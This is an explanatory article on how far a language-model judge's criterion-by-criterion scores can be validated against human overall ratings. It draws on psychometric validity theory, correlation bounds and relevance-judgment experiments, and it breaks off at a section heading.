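# Validating a model's criterion-by-criterion judgments when humans have rated only the whole

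## Overall ratings, criterion scores and what validation means

To find out whether a chatbot, summarizer or search system has improved, developers often have a separate large language model grade its outputs, because human readers are slow and expensive. Researchers call the grading model an "LLM-as-a-judge", or simply a judge. Here, "judge" means the model together with its prompt, settings and rubric (the written guide to scoring).

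Suppose a judge reads a chatbot's answer to a question about a medicine and scores it out of 5 on three criteria: accuracy 5, completeness 3 and clarity 4. The only human record for the same answer is an overall rating of 4 out of 5. The judge's criterion scores average 4, which matches the human rating, but so would 3 for accuracy, 5 for completeness and 4 for clarity. A developer would add missing information if they believed the first set of scores, and check the facts if they believed the second. We can't tell from the overall rating which set is right. A criterion label, meaning a person's rating of a single criterion such as accuracy, would help, but nobody collected one. The problem is how far anyone can test the criterion scores with few or no such labels.

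### The scores developers want and the ratings they have

Teachers distinguish a holistic rubric, which yields one grade, from an analytic rubric, which yields a grade for each criterion. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, present open-source software for judging with rubrics and make the analytic kind the default, mainly because a developer who knows which criterion a system fails can work on that one. The software also requires a short written reason for every verdict, which a person can audit, although Rao and Callison-Burch warn that a model's explanations are rationalizations after the fact. It scores each criterion in a separate call to the model to reduce halo, the influence of a general impression on every score.

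They also use criterion scores to revise an AI agent's skills and to provide rewards in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores on its own outputs. A mislabeled score is more serious in training than in a report, where it misleads a reader, because training pushes the next model toward whatever the score actually rewards.

Human ratings are usually coarser than a model's criterion-by-criterion scores, partly because detailed ratings cost more. Each added criterion requires another judgment per output, often from someone who understands that criterion. *iRULER*, a 2026 study of rubric-based feedback for writers, used a model judge to score essays and checked its scores against experts' on each criterion. Experts were hard to recruit, so the check covered only one of the study's writing tasks and relied on two English tutors. Each tutor rated 60 essays for $70.50, and together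 they covered 96 of the 192 essays.

Some human ratings also lack criterion scores because people gave them before the developer wrote the rubric. Preference votes are even coarser than overall ratings. A vote in MT-Bench, a widely used set of chatbot comparisons, records only whether answer A is better, answer B is better or they tie, without the reason.

The shortage exists partly because researchers overlook comparisons they could make, though. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 3,334 papers on natural language generation. Model judges appeared in under 1 percent of papers before 2023 and in 46 percent in 2025, when human evaluation appeared in 43 percent. Only 16 percent of the 2025 papers checked a judge against people. Over the whole period, 433 papers used both a judge and human raters. Of these, 179 reported no comparison between the two,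 although about three quarters of those 179 had used both to measure at least one of the same criteria.

### Three claims behind "the judge agrees with humans"

Validation usually means alignment with human judgments. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) lists the common forms: correlation with quality ratings, similar rankings of systems, agreement with pairwise preferences and agreement with pooled human labels. A paper that reports any of these can leave readers assuming more than the comparison supports, so it helps to name the possible claims separately.

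The prediction claim concerns the composite score, a single number that a developer computes from the criterion scores. It holds if the composite predicts the overall rating people would give. In the example, 5, 3 and 4 should combine into something near 4. The evidence it needs is a comparison with human overall ratings, on outputs the developer did not use to choose the weights. Nobody has to know what the parts mean. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, imagine a test that correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat on hearing that they have failed an exam. If a psychologist wants only to forecast sweating, that coefficient and a description of the study are enough. (They call the outcome to be forecast the "criterion", a different sense from the one the word has in work on judges.)

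The measurement claim is that each criterion score measures the quality it is named after. If a psychologist claims that a test measures proneness to anxiety, it might instead measure academic ambition, since ambitious students may also sweat when they fail. A developer makes the same kind of claim by labeling a column of scores "accuracy". Comparing the total with overall human ratings is not enough to support this claim, because it tests the accuracy scores only through their contribution to the total. The developer needs either human labels for accuracy or proof that the score changes when only the answer's accuracy changes. The developer also needs some evidence that the score does not measure another quality, such as clarity.

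The profile claim is stronger, because it holds that the pattern of high and low scores shows what to fix. In the example, this means that completeness is the answer's weak point. For that to hold, the gap between the 3 and the 5 has to exceed the noise in both scores, and improving completeness has to improve the answer.

### Measures of agreement

Evidence for the prediction claim normally arrives as one of a few statistics, which also serve to compare criterion scores with criterion labels.

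Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Pearson's correlation measures how well the scores fit a straight line, while Spearman's uses only their rank order. Adding a constant to every score in one set changes neither, so if people give three answers 3, 4 and 5 and a judge gives them 1, 2 and 3, the correlation is still 1. For that reason *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, also reports the average absolute gap between judge and human grades, and separately tests agreement on pass or fail.

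Exact agreement is the share of items on which judge and human give the same score. It is zero for the three answers just described. This measure can be too strict on a fine scale. On 100 synthetic chatbot conversations, Rao and Callison-Burch's judge matched the reference label exactly 38 to 58 percent of the time on four graded criteria, but came within one step 85 to 93 percent of the time.

Exact agreement can also flatter a judge, when one label dominates and two raters would often coincide by luck. Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, corrects for this. As Banerjee (1999), in *Beyond kappa*, explains, it discounts the observed agreement by the agreement to expect from how often each rater uses each label:

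$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is observed agreement and $p_e$ is agreement expected by chance. Suppose a person and a judge each mark 90 of 100 answers as accurate and the other 10 as inaccurate. They agree on 82 accurate answers and 2 inaccurate ones, so $p_o$ is 0.84, even though the judge caught only two of the ten answers the person marked inaccurate. Since $p_e$ is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, kappa is 0.02 / 0.18, or about 0.11.

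Published gaps between exact agreement and kappa are less extreme but still large. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 21 judges, and the best one on MT-Bench had an exact agreement of 0.849 and a kappa of 0.511. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, cites a study that found an agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59 on the same data.

*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) points out that when one label is rare, kappa can fall toward zero even for a judge that handles the rare cases well. If 10 of 1,000 answers are dangerous, a judge that finds 9 of them and wrongly flags 50 safe answers gets a kappa of only about 0.25. A kappa is therefore hard to interpret without the label counts. On ordered scales, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones.

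Average agreement between judges and people doesn't show how well they agree on each criterion. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compared three judges with a human consensus on seven criteria for chatbot replies to users showing signs of psychosis. The average kappa was 0.66, but values for one judge on one criterion ranged from 0.34 to 1.00. In 70 papers that human annotators read closely, Yang and colleagues found that the median correlation between judges and people was moderately high for overall quality but near or below 0.4 for fluency and coherence. The correlations varied widely and the papers covered different tasks, so the 0.4 figure may not apply elsewhere. A low correlation also doesn't necessarily mean the judge is at fault, because people may disagree with one another about coherence, which limits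 how well any judge can match them.

### Reliability and validity

A measure is reliable if repeating it in much the same way gives much the same result. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) puts reliability and validity on one scale. Both involve agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait, and that agreement shows reliability when the methods are as similar as possible and validity when they are as different as possible. Running a judge twice on the same answer tests reliability. Comparing its accuracy score with an expert's independent fact-check is close to a test of validity. Comparing it with labels from a closely related model is closer to a reliability test than it may appear, which is one cause of circular validation.

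Reliability differs from criterion to criterion. On the dialogue dataset TopicalChat, *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports reliability coefficients of 0.70 to 0.87 for naturalness, coherence and engagingness. For "understandability" the coefficients were 0.34 to 0.53 whichever model did the judging, which is too low for those scores to measure much.

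Stable scores can still measure the wrong thing. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked seven judges whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, before and after small edits to the claims. The judges kept their verdict 94.5 percent of the time when an edit altered only the style, but changed it only 31.9 percent of the time when an edit changed the correct answer, according to human annotators.

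The measurement claim is a claim of construct validity. Cronbach and Meehl define a construct as an attribute we suppose people have and expect their test performance to reflect. They hold that construct validity applies whenever no available outside measure or agreed body of content fully defines the quality being measured. Clarity fits that description, and completeness mostly does too, since someone has to decide what a complete answer would contain.

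Without a definitive measure to compare a test against, validation has to rest on a pattern of results. Cronbach and Meehl continue their example with invented findings. The test correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and .68 with an existing anxiety scale, while its correlations with social class, career aims and values are negligible. The positive correlations support the view that the test measures anxiety, and the negligible ones count against academic ambition, which should have produced larger correlations.

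Campbell and Fiske require both convergent evidence, which is agreement between independent measures of the same quality, and discriminant evidence, which shows that measures of different qualities behave differently. A test can fail by correlating too highly with tests from which it should differ. They reprint a 1934 study by Kelley and Krey, who measured schoolchildren's courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive both by classmates' ratings and by a word-association test. Classmates' ratings of different traits correlated between .63 and .78, but the two measures of the same trait correlated only between .10 and .16. The ratings reflected the method, or the classmates' general opinion of a child, far more than courtesy or poise.

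For a model judge, the accuracy score should correlate more strongly with human accuracy labels than with human clarity labels, and preferably more strongly than with the judge's own clarity score. The second comparison is a demanding standard, since Campbell and Fiske thought it typically fails in research on individual differences. A high correlation between the judge's two scores could also come from the texts rather than from the judge, because careful writers may well be both accurate and clear.

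Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, argues that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, and to the actions people base on it, rather than to the test. On that view, a claim that a model judge is valid must specify how its scores will be interpreted and used. A judge's accuracy scores might be good enough to rank ten chatbots on average but far too noisy to justify blocking a single answer. Messick also describes two ways an interpretation can go wrong. The score may miss part of the quality it is meant to measure, as when an accuracy score responds to wrong dates but not to wrong reasoning, or it may reflect something irrelevant, as when an accuracy score rises with a confident tone. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, propose a stricter and simpler definition, under which a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute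 exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results.

### Reading a profile

Schools and testing companies dealt with the profile claim long before anyone applied it to a model's judgments. They report subscores, such as a mathematics score within a general exam, so that students know what to study. *An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores* (Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman, 2011) gives the example of an imaginary trainee teacher, Mary D. Poppins, who scored 12 out of 30 in mathematics on a test of four subjects. The natural advice is to study mathematics. If the subscore is wrong, she may waste her time, or the state may waste money on a remedial course for her.

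They check such advice with a method from Haberman, which estimates a student's true subscore, free of measurement error, once from the observed subscore and once from the total score. The subscore adds value only if it gives the more accurate estimate. The total can be more accurate because it rests on four times as many questions, and if the subjects overlap heavily, the extra questions also carry information about mathematics. For Mary, the estimate is 13.1 from her mathematics subscore and 18.3 from her total, against a group average of 19.4, so the choice matters. On this test, the mathematics subscore gives the more accurate estimate, with an accuracy index of .85 against .76 for the total. For language arts, social studies and science, the total is more accurate.

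Subscores often add no value beyond the total score. In a survey of 25 operational tests that Sinharay and colleagues describe, 16 had no subscore that added value. *The Use of Subscores in Higher Education* (Meijer, Boevé and colleagues, 2017) applied the same check to two university exams. One exam was divided into factual knowledge and conceptual understanding, a distinction teachers would find meaningful, but the two subscores had index values of .52 and .58, compared with .80 for the total score in both cases.

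The arithmetic does not transfer directly to judges, because a criterion score is usually one reading of a text rather than a sum over 30 questions, but the standard behind it still applies. Meijer and colleagues quote the American testing standards, under which anyone who reports several scores should demonstrate "the distinctiveness and reliability of the separate scores". A judge's completeness score should measure completeness better than its composite score does. Otherwise, the advice to work on completeness has no basis.

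Even if criterion scores are distinct and reliable, the advice based on them may not work. Meijer and colleagues cite Sinharay's complaint that few studies had tested the conclusions people draw from subscores. Such a test is not hard to design for a model judge. Editors could revise some answers on the criterion with the lowest score and others on a randomly chosen criterion. People who do not know which is which could then give the revised answers overall ratings, which are the right kind of human data for this test.

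## What agreement with an overall rating can prove about one criterion

A judge's accuracy scores can correlate with people's overall ratings and still have little to do with accuracy. Two correlations determine how weak the link to accuracy can be: $a$, between the judge's accuracy score and the human overall rating, and $b$, between an answer's true accuracy (what a flawless fact-check would find) and the same rating. The developer wants to know $r$, the correlation between the judge's accuracy score and true accuracy, but the data on hand give only $a$. Estimating $b$ also requires accuracy labels, so a developer who has none must assume a value or borrow one from another dataset. Suppose for now that $b$ is known.

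### The range that two correlations leave open

The limits on $r$ exist because a variance cannot be negative. Suppose that $a$ is 0.6, $b$ is 0.7 and $r$ is −0.5, and that the judge's score, true accuracy and the overall rating are each scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. The judge's score plus true accuracy minus 1.3 times the overall rating would then have a variance of 1 + 1 + 1.69 + 2(−0.5) − 2.6(0.6) − 2.6(0.7), which is −0.69. So $r$ cannot be −0.5 when $a$ is 0.6 and $b$ is 0.7.

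A matrix of the three correlations rules out all the impossible values at once. Its eigenvalues are the variances of three particular weighted sums, so none of them can be negative. The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, which means, as *Putting probabilities first. How Hilbert space generates and constrains them* (2019) explains, that it cannot be negative either. For three variables, *Graph-Based Correlation Matrix Generation* (2026) writes the condition out, and in the present notation it is:

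$$1 - a^2 - b^2 - r^2 + 2abr \ge 0$$

Solving for $r$ gives the range:

$$ab - \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)} \;\le\; r \;\le\; ab + \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

If $a$ = 0.6 and $b$ = 0.7, the product is 0.42 and the square root is 0.57, so $r$ can lie anywhere from −0.15 to 0.99. The judge's accuracy score might be almost perfect, or it might tend slightly in the wrong direction. If both correlations are 0.9, which is higher than most studies report, $r$ can lie anywhere from 0.62 to 1.

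The LessWrong post *When is correlation transitive* derives the range differently, which shows where its width comes from. It splits the judge's score into a part that follows the overall rating and a leftover part, and does the same for true accuracy. The parts that follow the rating contribute $ab$ to $r$. The leftovers contribute the square root multiplied by their correlation, which can be anything from −1 to 1. Overall ratings carry no information about that correlation, because the leftovers are the parts the ratings do not track. Collecting ten times as many ratings would make the estimate of $a$ more precise but would not narrow the range. The post proves that both ends of the range can occur.

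For positive $a$ and $b$, the lower limit is above zero only when $ab$ exceeds the square root. Squaring both sides reduces this to $a^2 + b^2 > 1$, the rule that R-bloggers' *Correlation is not transitive, in general at least* gives for knowing the sign of the third correlation. In the first example the squares add up to 0.85, so $r$ is not guaranteed to be positive. If $a$ and $b$ are equal, both must exceed about 0.71. Even then, $r$ is only guaranteed to be above zero, and an accuracy score that correlates 0.05 with accuracy is useless.

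### Different scores, same total

The bound assumes we don't know how people combine the criteria into a single overall rating. Knowing the formula would not be enough to validate the judgments on each criterion. Suppose people rate an answer by averaging its accuracy and clarity, and a judge measures both perfectly but swaps their labels. The average of the judge's scores would match the human rating exactly, even though its accuracy and clarity scores would be wrong whenever the two differ.

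| Answer | True accuracy | True clarity | Human overall rating | Judge's "accuracy" | Judge's "clarity" | Judge's composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 3.5 | 2 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 3.5 | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 |

The composite matches the human rating on every answer, yet the judge's accuracy score correlates −0.8 with actual accuracy because its columns are swapped. Comparing the accuracy column with the overall ratings doesn't reveal the swap, since that correlation is 0.32 whether or not the columns are swapped. With $a$ and $b$ both at 0.32, the bound runs from −0.8 to 1, with this judge at the lower end and a judge with the correct columns at the upper end. More answers would not distinguish the two judges, because the swap never changes the composite.

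Swapping two criteria's scores is only the simplest way to get the same overall rating from different scores. If three equally weighted criteria, each scored from 1 to 5, average exactly 4, ten sets of scores are possible, including both sets from the medicine example (5, 3, 4 and 3, 5, 4). If people round their overall ratings to whole numbers, 31 sets fit a rating of 4. With five criteria and an exact average of 4, there are 121 possible sets.

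Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable when different values of it predict the same data. The problem also arises in neural networks that first recognize concepts in an image and then combine them into an answer. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) considers a network that must decide whether two handwritten digits have an odd sum. The network can get every answer right by reading the digits or by registering only whether each one is odd or even. Training on the final answers cannot favor the first solution, even when the programmer supplies the correct rule for combining the digits. A driving system can likewise confuse pedestrians with red lights, because the car has to stop for both. In criterion-by-criterion judging, the composite formula corresponds to the combining rule, and the criterion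 scores correspond to the digits.

If the network also learns the combining rule, even more wrong solutions fit the overall labels. A developer who chooses weights by fitting them to overall ratings faces a similar problem. Labeling some of the individual parts may help more than collecting more overall labels. In *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026), two digit images labeled only "sum 10" have nine possible readings, and one labeled image of each digit is enough to identify the correct one.

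A model judge can agree with people on overall scores but disagree about which behaviors occurred. For *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) had five people rate each of 50 conversations that tested a chatbot's behavior, then compared their ratings with a model judge's. The overall scores had a correlation of 0.84. The people and the judge also marked which behaviors they had seen from a list of good and bad ones. Agreement on these, measured by an F1 score that combines missed behaviors and false alarms into a number from 0 to 1, was 0.69 for good behaviors and 0.11 for bad ones. Petrova and Burden concluded that the people and the judge often reached similar verdicts for different reasons, though they allow that vague definitions or the annotation screen may explain part of the gap. The 0.11 may also be imprecise because few of the conversations were clear failures.

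### How closely real criteria follow the overall score

In practice, the width of the range depends largely on $b$, which is fairly high in the best-known essay data. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (Kumar, Mathias and colleagues, 2021) used nearly 13,000 school essays in eight sets, with scores for traits such as content, organization and word choice. Trait scores correlated above 0.7 with the overall score in every set.

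Some of that agreement is built in, because in two of the eight sets the overall score is calculated from the trait scores. The trait scores for the other six come from *ASAP++* (2018), in which one annotator scored all of an essay's traits, so that person's general impression of the essay may have raised its trait scores together. If a $b$ of 0.7 is taken at face value, a judge's trait score must correlate more than 0.71 with the overall score to guarantee a positive correlation with the trait. At $a$ = 0.8, $r$ could still be as low as 0.13.

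Correlations between trait and overall scores vary more widely in other data. *ICLE++* (Li and Ng, 2024) contains 1,006 persuasive essays by university students learning English, each scored by two annotators on ten traits. Correlations with overall quality ranged from 0.50 for thesis clarity to 0.72 for persuasiveness. For chatbot answers, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports correlations with overall helpfulness of 0.94 for correctness, 0.50 for coherence and 0.06 for verbosity.

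| Criterion | $b$ | Possible $r$ if $a$ = 0.6 | $a$ needed to guarantee a positive $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, chatbot answers | 0.94 | 0.30 to 0.83 | above 0.33 |
| Persuasiveness, student essays | 0.72 | −0.13 to 0.99 | above 0.70 |
| Thesis clarity, student essays | 0.50 | −0.40 to 0.99 | above 0.87 |
| Verbosity, chatbot answers | 0.06 | −0.76 to 0.83 | above 0.99 |

Correctness is the only criterion here for which moderate agreement with overall ratings proves anything. But a judge that copied the overall helpfulness rating into its correctness column would correlate 0.94 with correctness without checking any facts. When $b$ is that high, overall ratings can show that a correctness score is associated with correctness, but not that it reflects anything beyond a general impression.

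The essay data also show that scores for the wrong criterion can agree better with the overall rating than scores for the right one. Li and Ng's human scores for prompt adherence (how well an essay stays on topic) correlate 0.52 with overall quality, while their scores for technical quality (grammar, spelling and punctuation) correlate 0.57. If a judge reported the technical-quality scores as "prompt adherence", a developer choosing between the two sets by agreement with the overall rating would pick the mislabeled one, although it correlates 0.28 with the actual prompt-adherence scores.

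Borrowing $b$ from an older dataset is also risky, because $b$ changes with the outputs being rated. In HelpSteer2's predecessor, helpfulness correlated 0.85 with correctness and 0.63 with coherence. Wang and colleagues attribute the change in HelpSteer2 to stronger models. Nearly all the newer answers were coherent, so coherence no longer helped much to distinguish helpful answers from unhelpful ones.

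### Assumptions that narrow the range

Developers can draw a stronger conclusion by making further assumptions, such as that the weights people give each criterion are known. If accuracy counts for 70 percent and clarity for 30, the swapped judge can be detected, because its composite for the first answer in the table is 2.9 when it should be 4.1. Smaller errors can still cancel out. An accuracy score that is one point too high goes unnoticed if the clarity score is 2.3 points too low, and on a five-point scale this can hide an accuracy error of up to 1.7 points. With a 90/10 split the limit falls to 0.44 points, but clarity could be wrong by the whole length of the scale. Known weights therefore limit undetected errors on the criterion that dominates the overall rating but do little to limit them on the others.

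The weight of each criterion is rarely known unless someone calculated the overall score by formula, as in two of Kumar and colleagues' essay sets. Li and Ng estimated the weights for their essays by regression, from 0.26 for persuasiveness down to 0.05 for thesis clarity, but they needed human scores on all ten traits. People also don't apply the same weights to every text. One essay in Li and Ng's collection, on abolishing prisons, got the top score of 4 for vocabulary and thesis clarity but 2 for persuasiveness. The regression weights predict an overall score of about 3.0, but the annotators gave it 2.5, so the weak argument lowered the score more than a weighted average would.

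What people care about also varies with the task. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) searched annotators' written reasons for words associated with different qualities. Words about correctness appeared in 49 percent of the reasons overall, but the share ranged from 42 to 68 percent across parts of the data. Word counts are a crude measure of weights, but differences this large are hard to reconcile with one fixed formula.

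A developer who knows the weights might also calculate the missing $b$ by assuming that the criteria vary independently. If $k$ independent criteria have equal weights and equal spread, each correlates $1/\sqrt{k}$ with their average, which is 0.71 for two criteria and 0.32 for ten. But the criteria were not independent in the essay data, where every pair of Li and Ng's ten traits correlated positively, from 0.28 to 0.69, and every trait correlated at least 0.50 with overall quality. Even if the criteria were independent, that would imply low values of $b$, which widen the range.

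The most powerful assumption is that the judge's errors on a criterion are unrelated to the other criteria and to the human raters' own errors. The judge's score for accuracy is then related to the overall rating only because both depend on accuracy itself, so $a = rb$ and $r = a/b$. In the running example, $r$ is 0.6/0.7, or 0.86, which is a single encouraging value instead of a range from −0.15 to 0.99.

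Halo violates this assumption because it is an error related to the other criteria. If a judge's accuracy score is a noisy copy of its general impression, and the noise is unrelated to accuracy, then $r$ is $ab$, or 0.42, about half of what the formula gives. According to *When is correlation transitive*, $ab$ is also the average to expect when nothing else is known about three variables. The assumption can be partly checked. Since $r$ cannot exceed 1, the assumption must be false if $a$ is larger than $b$. The grammar scores in the prompt-adherence column would fail this check, because their $a$ is 0.57 and their $b$ is 0.52. The check is only partial because a halo judge with an $a$ of 0.6 and a $b$ of 0.7 would pass.

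Copying the overall rating onto accuracy as a stand-in label goes further still, because it amounts to assuming that $b$ is 1.

### Noise in the ratings

Random inconsistency in people's overall ratings lowers both $a$ and $b$. Each is multiplied by the square root of the ratings' reliability, which is the share of their variance that is not noise. If both correlations would be 0.9 with noise-free ratings but the reliability is 0.5, the developer will observe about 0.64 for each. For the same judge, the range then widens from between 0.62 and 1 to between −0.19 and 1.

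Real ratings can be noisier than that. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), three people scored 54 submissions in each of three tasks, and the correlation between two raters' scores averaged only 0.30. Averaging the three raters' scores removes some of the noise, and by the standard formula the average has a reliability of about 0.56. Even a perfect score would correlate at most 0.75 with that average. The judge's scores correlated 0.30 with it. If some criterion reached the maximum $b$ of 0.75, the judge's score could still correlate anywhere from −0.41 to 0.86 with that criterion.

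With two or more ratings per output, a developer can estimate the ratings' reliability and undo the shrinkage by dividing $a$ and $b$ by the square root of that reliability. In the running example, a reliability of 0.8 would raise 0.6 and 0.7 to 0.67 and 0.78, changing the range to 0.06 to 0.99. The correction removes only the noise on which raters differ. If they all give too much credit to a confident tone, their agreement counts as reliability, and a judge with the same weakness benefits from it.

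Noise in criterion labels also matters when a developer borrows $b$ from a study that collected them. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026) reports agreement among people grading German students' answers. It uses Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and works for more than two raters. On one economics task, alpha was 0.65 for the total score but 0.04 for whether the answer had a proper conclusion, and all the raters agreed about the conclusion on only 29 percent of answers. Any correlation between such labels and the total would probably understate how much conclusions matter. Errors can also push $b$ upward if the same person rates both the criterion and the whole, as in HelpSteer2, because a passing good mood raises both ratings.

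The judge's score also contains noise, which lowers the top of the range. For coherence on the HelpSteer2 data, *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* reports reliabilities between 0.40 and 0.68, depending on the judge. A score with a reliability of 0.40 cannot correlate more than 0.63 with true coherence, even if the bound is higher. Correcting the correlation for this noise would be misleading, because the developer will use the noisy score. Averaging several runs of the judge can reduce the noise that varies between runs.

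## Combining criterion scores and comparing the result with the overall rating

To check a judge's criterion scores against overall human ratings, developers usually apply a rule that combines the scores into a composite, then compare the composite with the ratings. They repeat the comparison with one criterion left out at a time.

The first two steps test nothing on their own. The third step tests the prediction claim, provided the developer didn't use the same ratings to choose the rule. The fourth shows how much each criterion score adds to the prediction, so it also bears on that claim. No step directly tests the measurement claim or the profile claim, because people never rate the individual criteria.

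### From four scores to one label

In *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments*, Farzi and Dietz (2025) carried out all four steps on search results. Human assessors had labeled passages for their relevance to a query, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). Farzi and Dietz had a small model, LLaMA-3-8B, score each passage from 0 to 3 on four criteria, with a separate prompt for each. The criteria were exactness (how precisely the passage answers the query), topicality (whether it is about the same subject as the query), coverage (how much of the passage deals with the query), and contextual fit (whether the passage supplies useful background).

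One of their rules adds up the four scores and converts the sum into a relevance label:

| Sum of the four scores | 10–12 | 7–9 | 5–6 | 0–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance label | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

One query was whether larger lobsters become tougher when cooked. A passage about overcooked lobster tails scored 1 for exactness and 2 on the other three criteria, for a total of 7 and a label of 2. A passage comparing the meat of the tail, claws and knuckles scored 2 for topicality and 1 on the other three, for a total of 5 and a label of 1. The human labels were also 2 and 1. But 91 of the 256 possible sets of four scores lead to a label of 2. One of them has 0 for topicality and 3 for everything else, which would mean a passage that answers the query precisely but is about another subject.

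Farzi and Dietz chose the cut-offs that gave the highest correlation with human judgments on a separate development set. This is good practice for prediction, but it can hide errors in the criterion scores. Averaging the four scores and rounding would have given a sum of 6 a label of 2, and a sum of 2 a label of 1. The tuned rule is stricter, giving 1 and 0, presumably to compensate for a judge that scores too high. The same cut-offs might suit a judge that scores slightly too high on every criterion or far too high on one. If every coverage score were a point too high, raising each cut-off by a point would correct all the labels but leave the coverage scores wrong.

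Another common rule is regression, which finds the weights that best predict the human ratings from the criterion scores. When two scores are highly correlated, weight can shift from one to the other with little effect on the prediction. A large weight is therefore weak evidence that a criterion matters and no evidence that its score is valid.

Naive Bayes works with probabilities instead. For each possible label $y$, it multiplies how common the label is by how often each criterion score $s_k$ occurs with it:

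$$P(y \mid s_1, \dots, s_4) \propto P(y)\prod_{k=1}^{4} P(s_k \mid y)$$

The formula assumes that the scores are independent once the label is known. Suppose half of all passages are relevant, and the judge gives 60 percent of the relevant ones and 20 percent of the others a coverage score of 3. A passage with a 3 is then 75 percent likely to be relevant. If the judge copied its coverage score into the other three columns, the copies would add no information, but the formula would count the same evidence four times and raise the probability to 99 percent.

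The fourth rule is to prompt the model again with the query, the passage and the four scores, and have it return a label. This is the weakest test of the criterion scores because the model can reread the passage and ignore them, so the label could be right even if all four scores were random.

### Good rankings from poor labels

The main dataset had 25 queries and about 4,400 query-passage pairs. Farzi and Dietz used the judge's labels to rank search systems from a 2023 competition, then compared that ranking with the one based on human labels. They measured each system's quality mainly by NDCG@10, which is higher when the most relevant passages are near the top of the first ten results. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.994 when a second prompt combined the criterion scores and 0.990 when the scores were added together.

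The individual labels were much worse. With the second prompt, 39 percent matched the human label and another 38 percent were one step away. The remaining 23 percent were off by two or three steps, nearly always because the judge was too generous. It gave 2,213 passages a label of 2, while the assessors gave that label to 808. Labeling every passage irrelevant would have matched 45 percent of the human labels, more than the judge did, but would have made ranking impossible.

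Both results can hold because a ranking depends on averages. If the judge is equally generous to every system, their order doesn't change. Random errors also tend to cancel out. Suppose a judge's errors have a standard deviation of one full point and are unrelated to one another. The average error over 250 passages, ten for each of 25 queries, has a standard deviation of about 0.06. The judge would then correctly order two systems whose true averages differ by 0.2 points about 99 percent of the time.

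Farzi and Dietz's earlier paper on the same competition, *Best in Tau@LLMJudge* (2024), compared three ways of combining the scores. The table also includes the rival entry with the highest kappa. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs of systems that appear in the same order in both rankings, minus the share that appear in opposite orders.

| Method | Kendall's tau, ranking of systems | Cohen's kappa, individual labels |
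|---|---|---|
| Four criteria, second prompt | 0.948 | 0.18 |
| Four criteria, sum with cut-offs | 0.930 | 0.21 |
| Four criteria, naive Bayes | 0.913 | 0.17 |
| Rival with the highest kappa | 0.901 | 0.29 |

The first three rows use the same criterion scores, so they differ only because of the combining rule. The rival has the best individual labels in the table but the worst ranking.

The correlation of 0.99 also depends on the measure of system quality. On a 2019 dataset, the second-prompt version reached 0.972 with NDCG@10 but only 0.349 with mean average precision, which considers all relevant passages rather than just the first ten results. The sum reached 0.671 with mean average precision. A lenient judge may distort that measure more because it labels many passages relevant.

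### Dropping one criterion at a time

On the main dataset, leaving out any one criterion lowered the correlation from 0.994 to 0.992 or 0.993. When Farzi and Dietz used a single criterion's score as the relevance label, the correlation was 0.994 for topicality, 0.990 for contextual fit, 0.989 for exactness and 0.987 for coverage. They treat differences of up to 0.005 as ties, so topicality alone was as good as all four criteria together.

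The best criterion changed from dataset to dataset. On a 2020 dataset, topicality was the worst of the four at 0.967, while each of the others reached 0.984, higher than the 0.972 for all four combined. Because no smaller set was consistently better, Farzi and Dietz recommend using all four, which is reasonable advice about the composite.

The correlation with human rankings is poor evidence that the separate criterion scores are valid. Each criterion's scores produced nearly the same ranking, so swapping the criteria's names would change almost nothing. The scores also moved together on individual passages. Only 31 percent of passages got a mix of high scores (2 or 3) and low ones (0 or 1). Some of this overlap is natural, because a passage on the wrong subject can hardly answer the query. Some may be a halo effect, and the correlation can't distinguish the two.

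Dropping criteria has the same weakness wherever scores overlap. Suppose two criterion scores each correlate 0.6 with the overall rating. If they correlate 0.9 with each other, their best weighted sum correlates 0.62 with the rating, and dropping either score lowers that correlation by only 0.02. If they correlate 0.2 with each other, the best sum correlates 0.77 with the rating, and dropping either score lowers that by 0.17. A small drop therefore means that the other scores already carry most of the same information about the overall rating, even if the dropped score was an excellent measure of its criterion.

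A large loss in predictive accuracy after dropping a criterion doesn't prove that its scores are valid either. If raters prefer long passages, dropping a "contextual fit" score that actually measures length will make the prediction worse.

### Rebuilding the judge's own overall score

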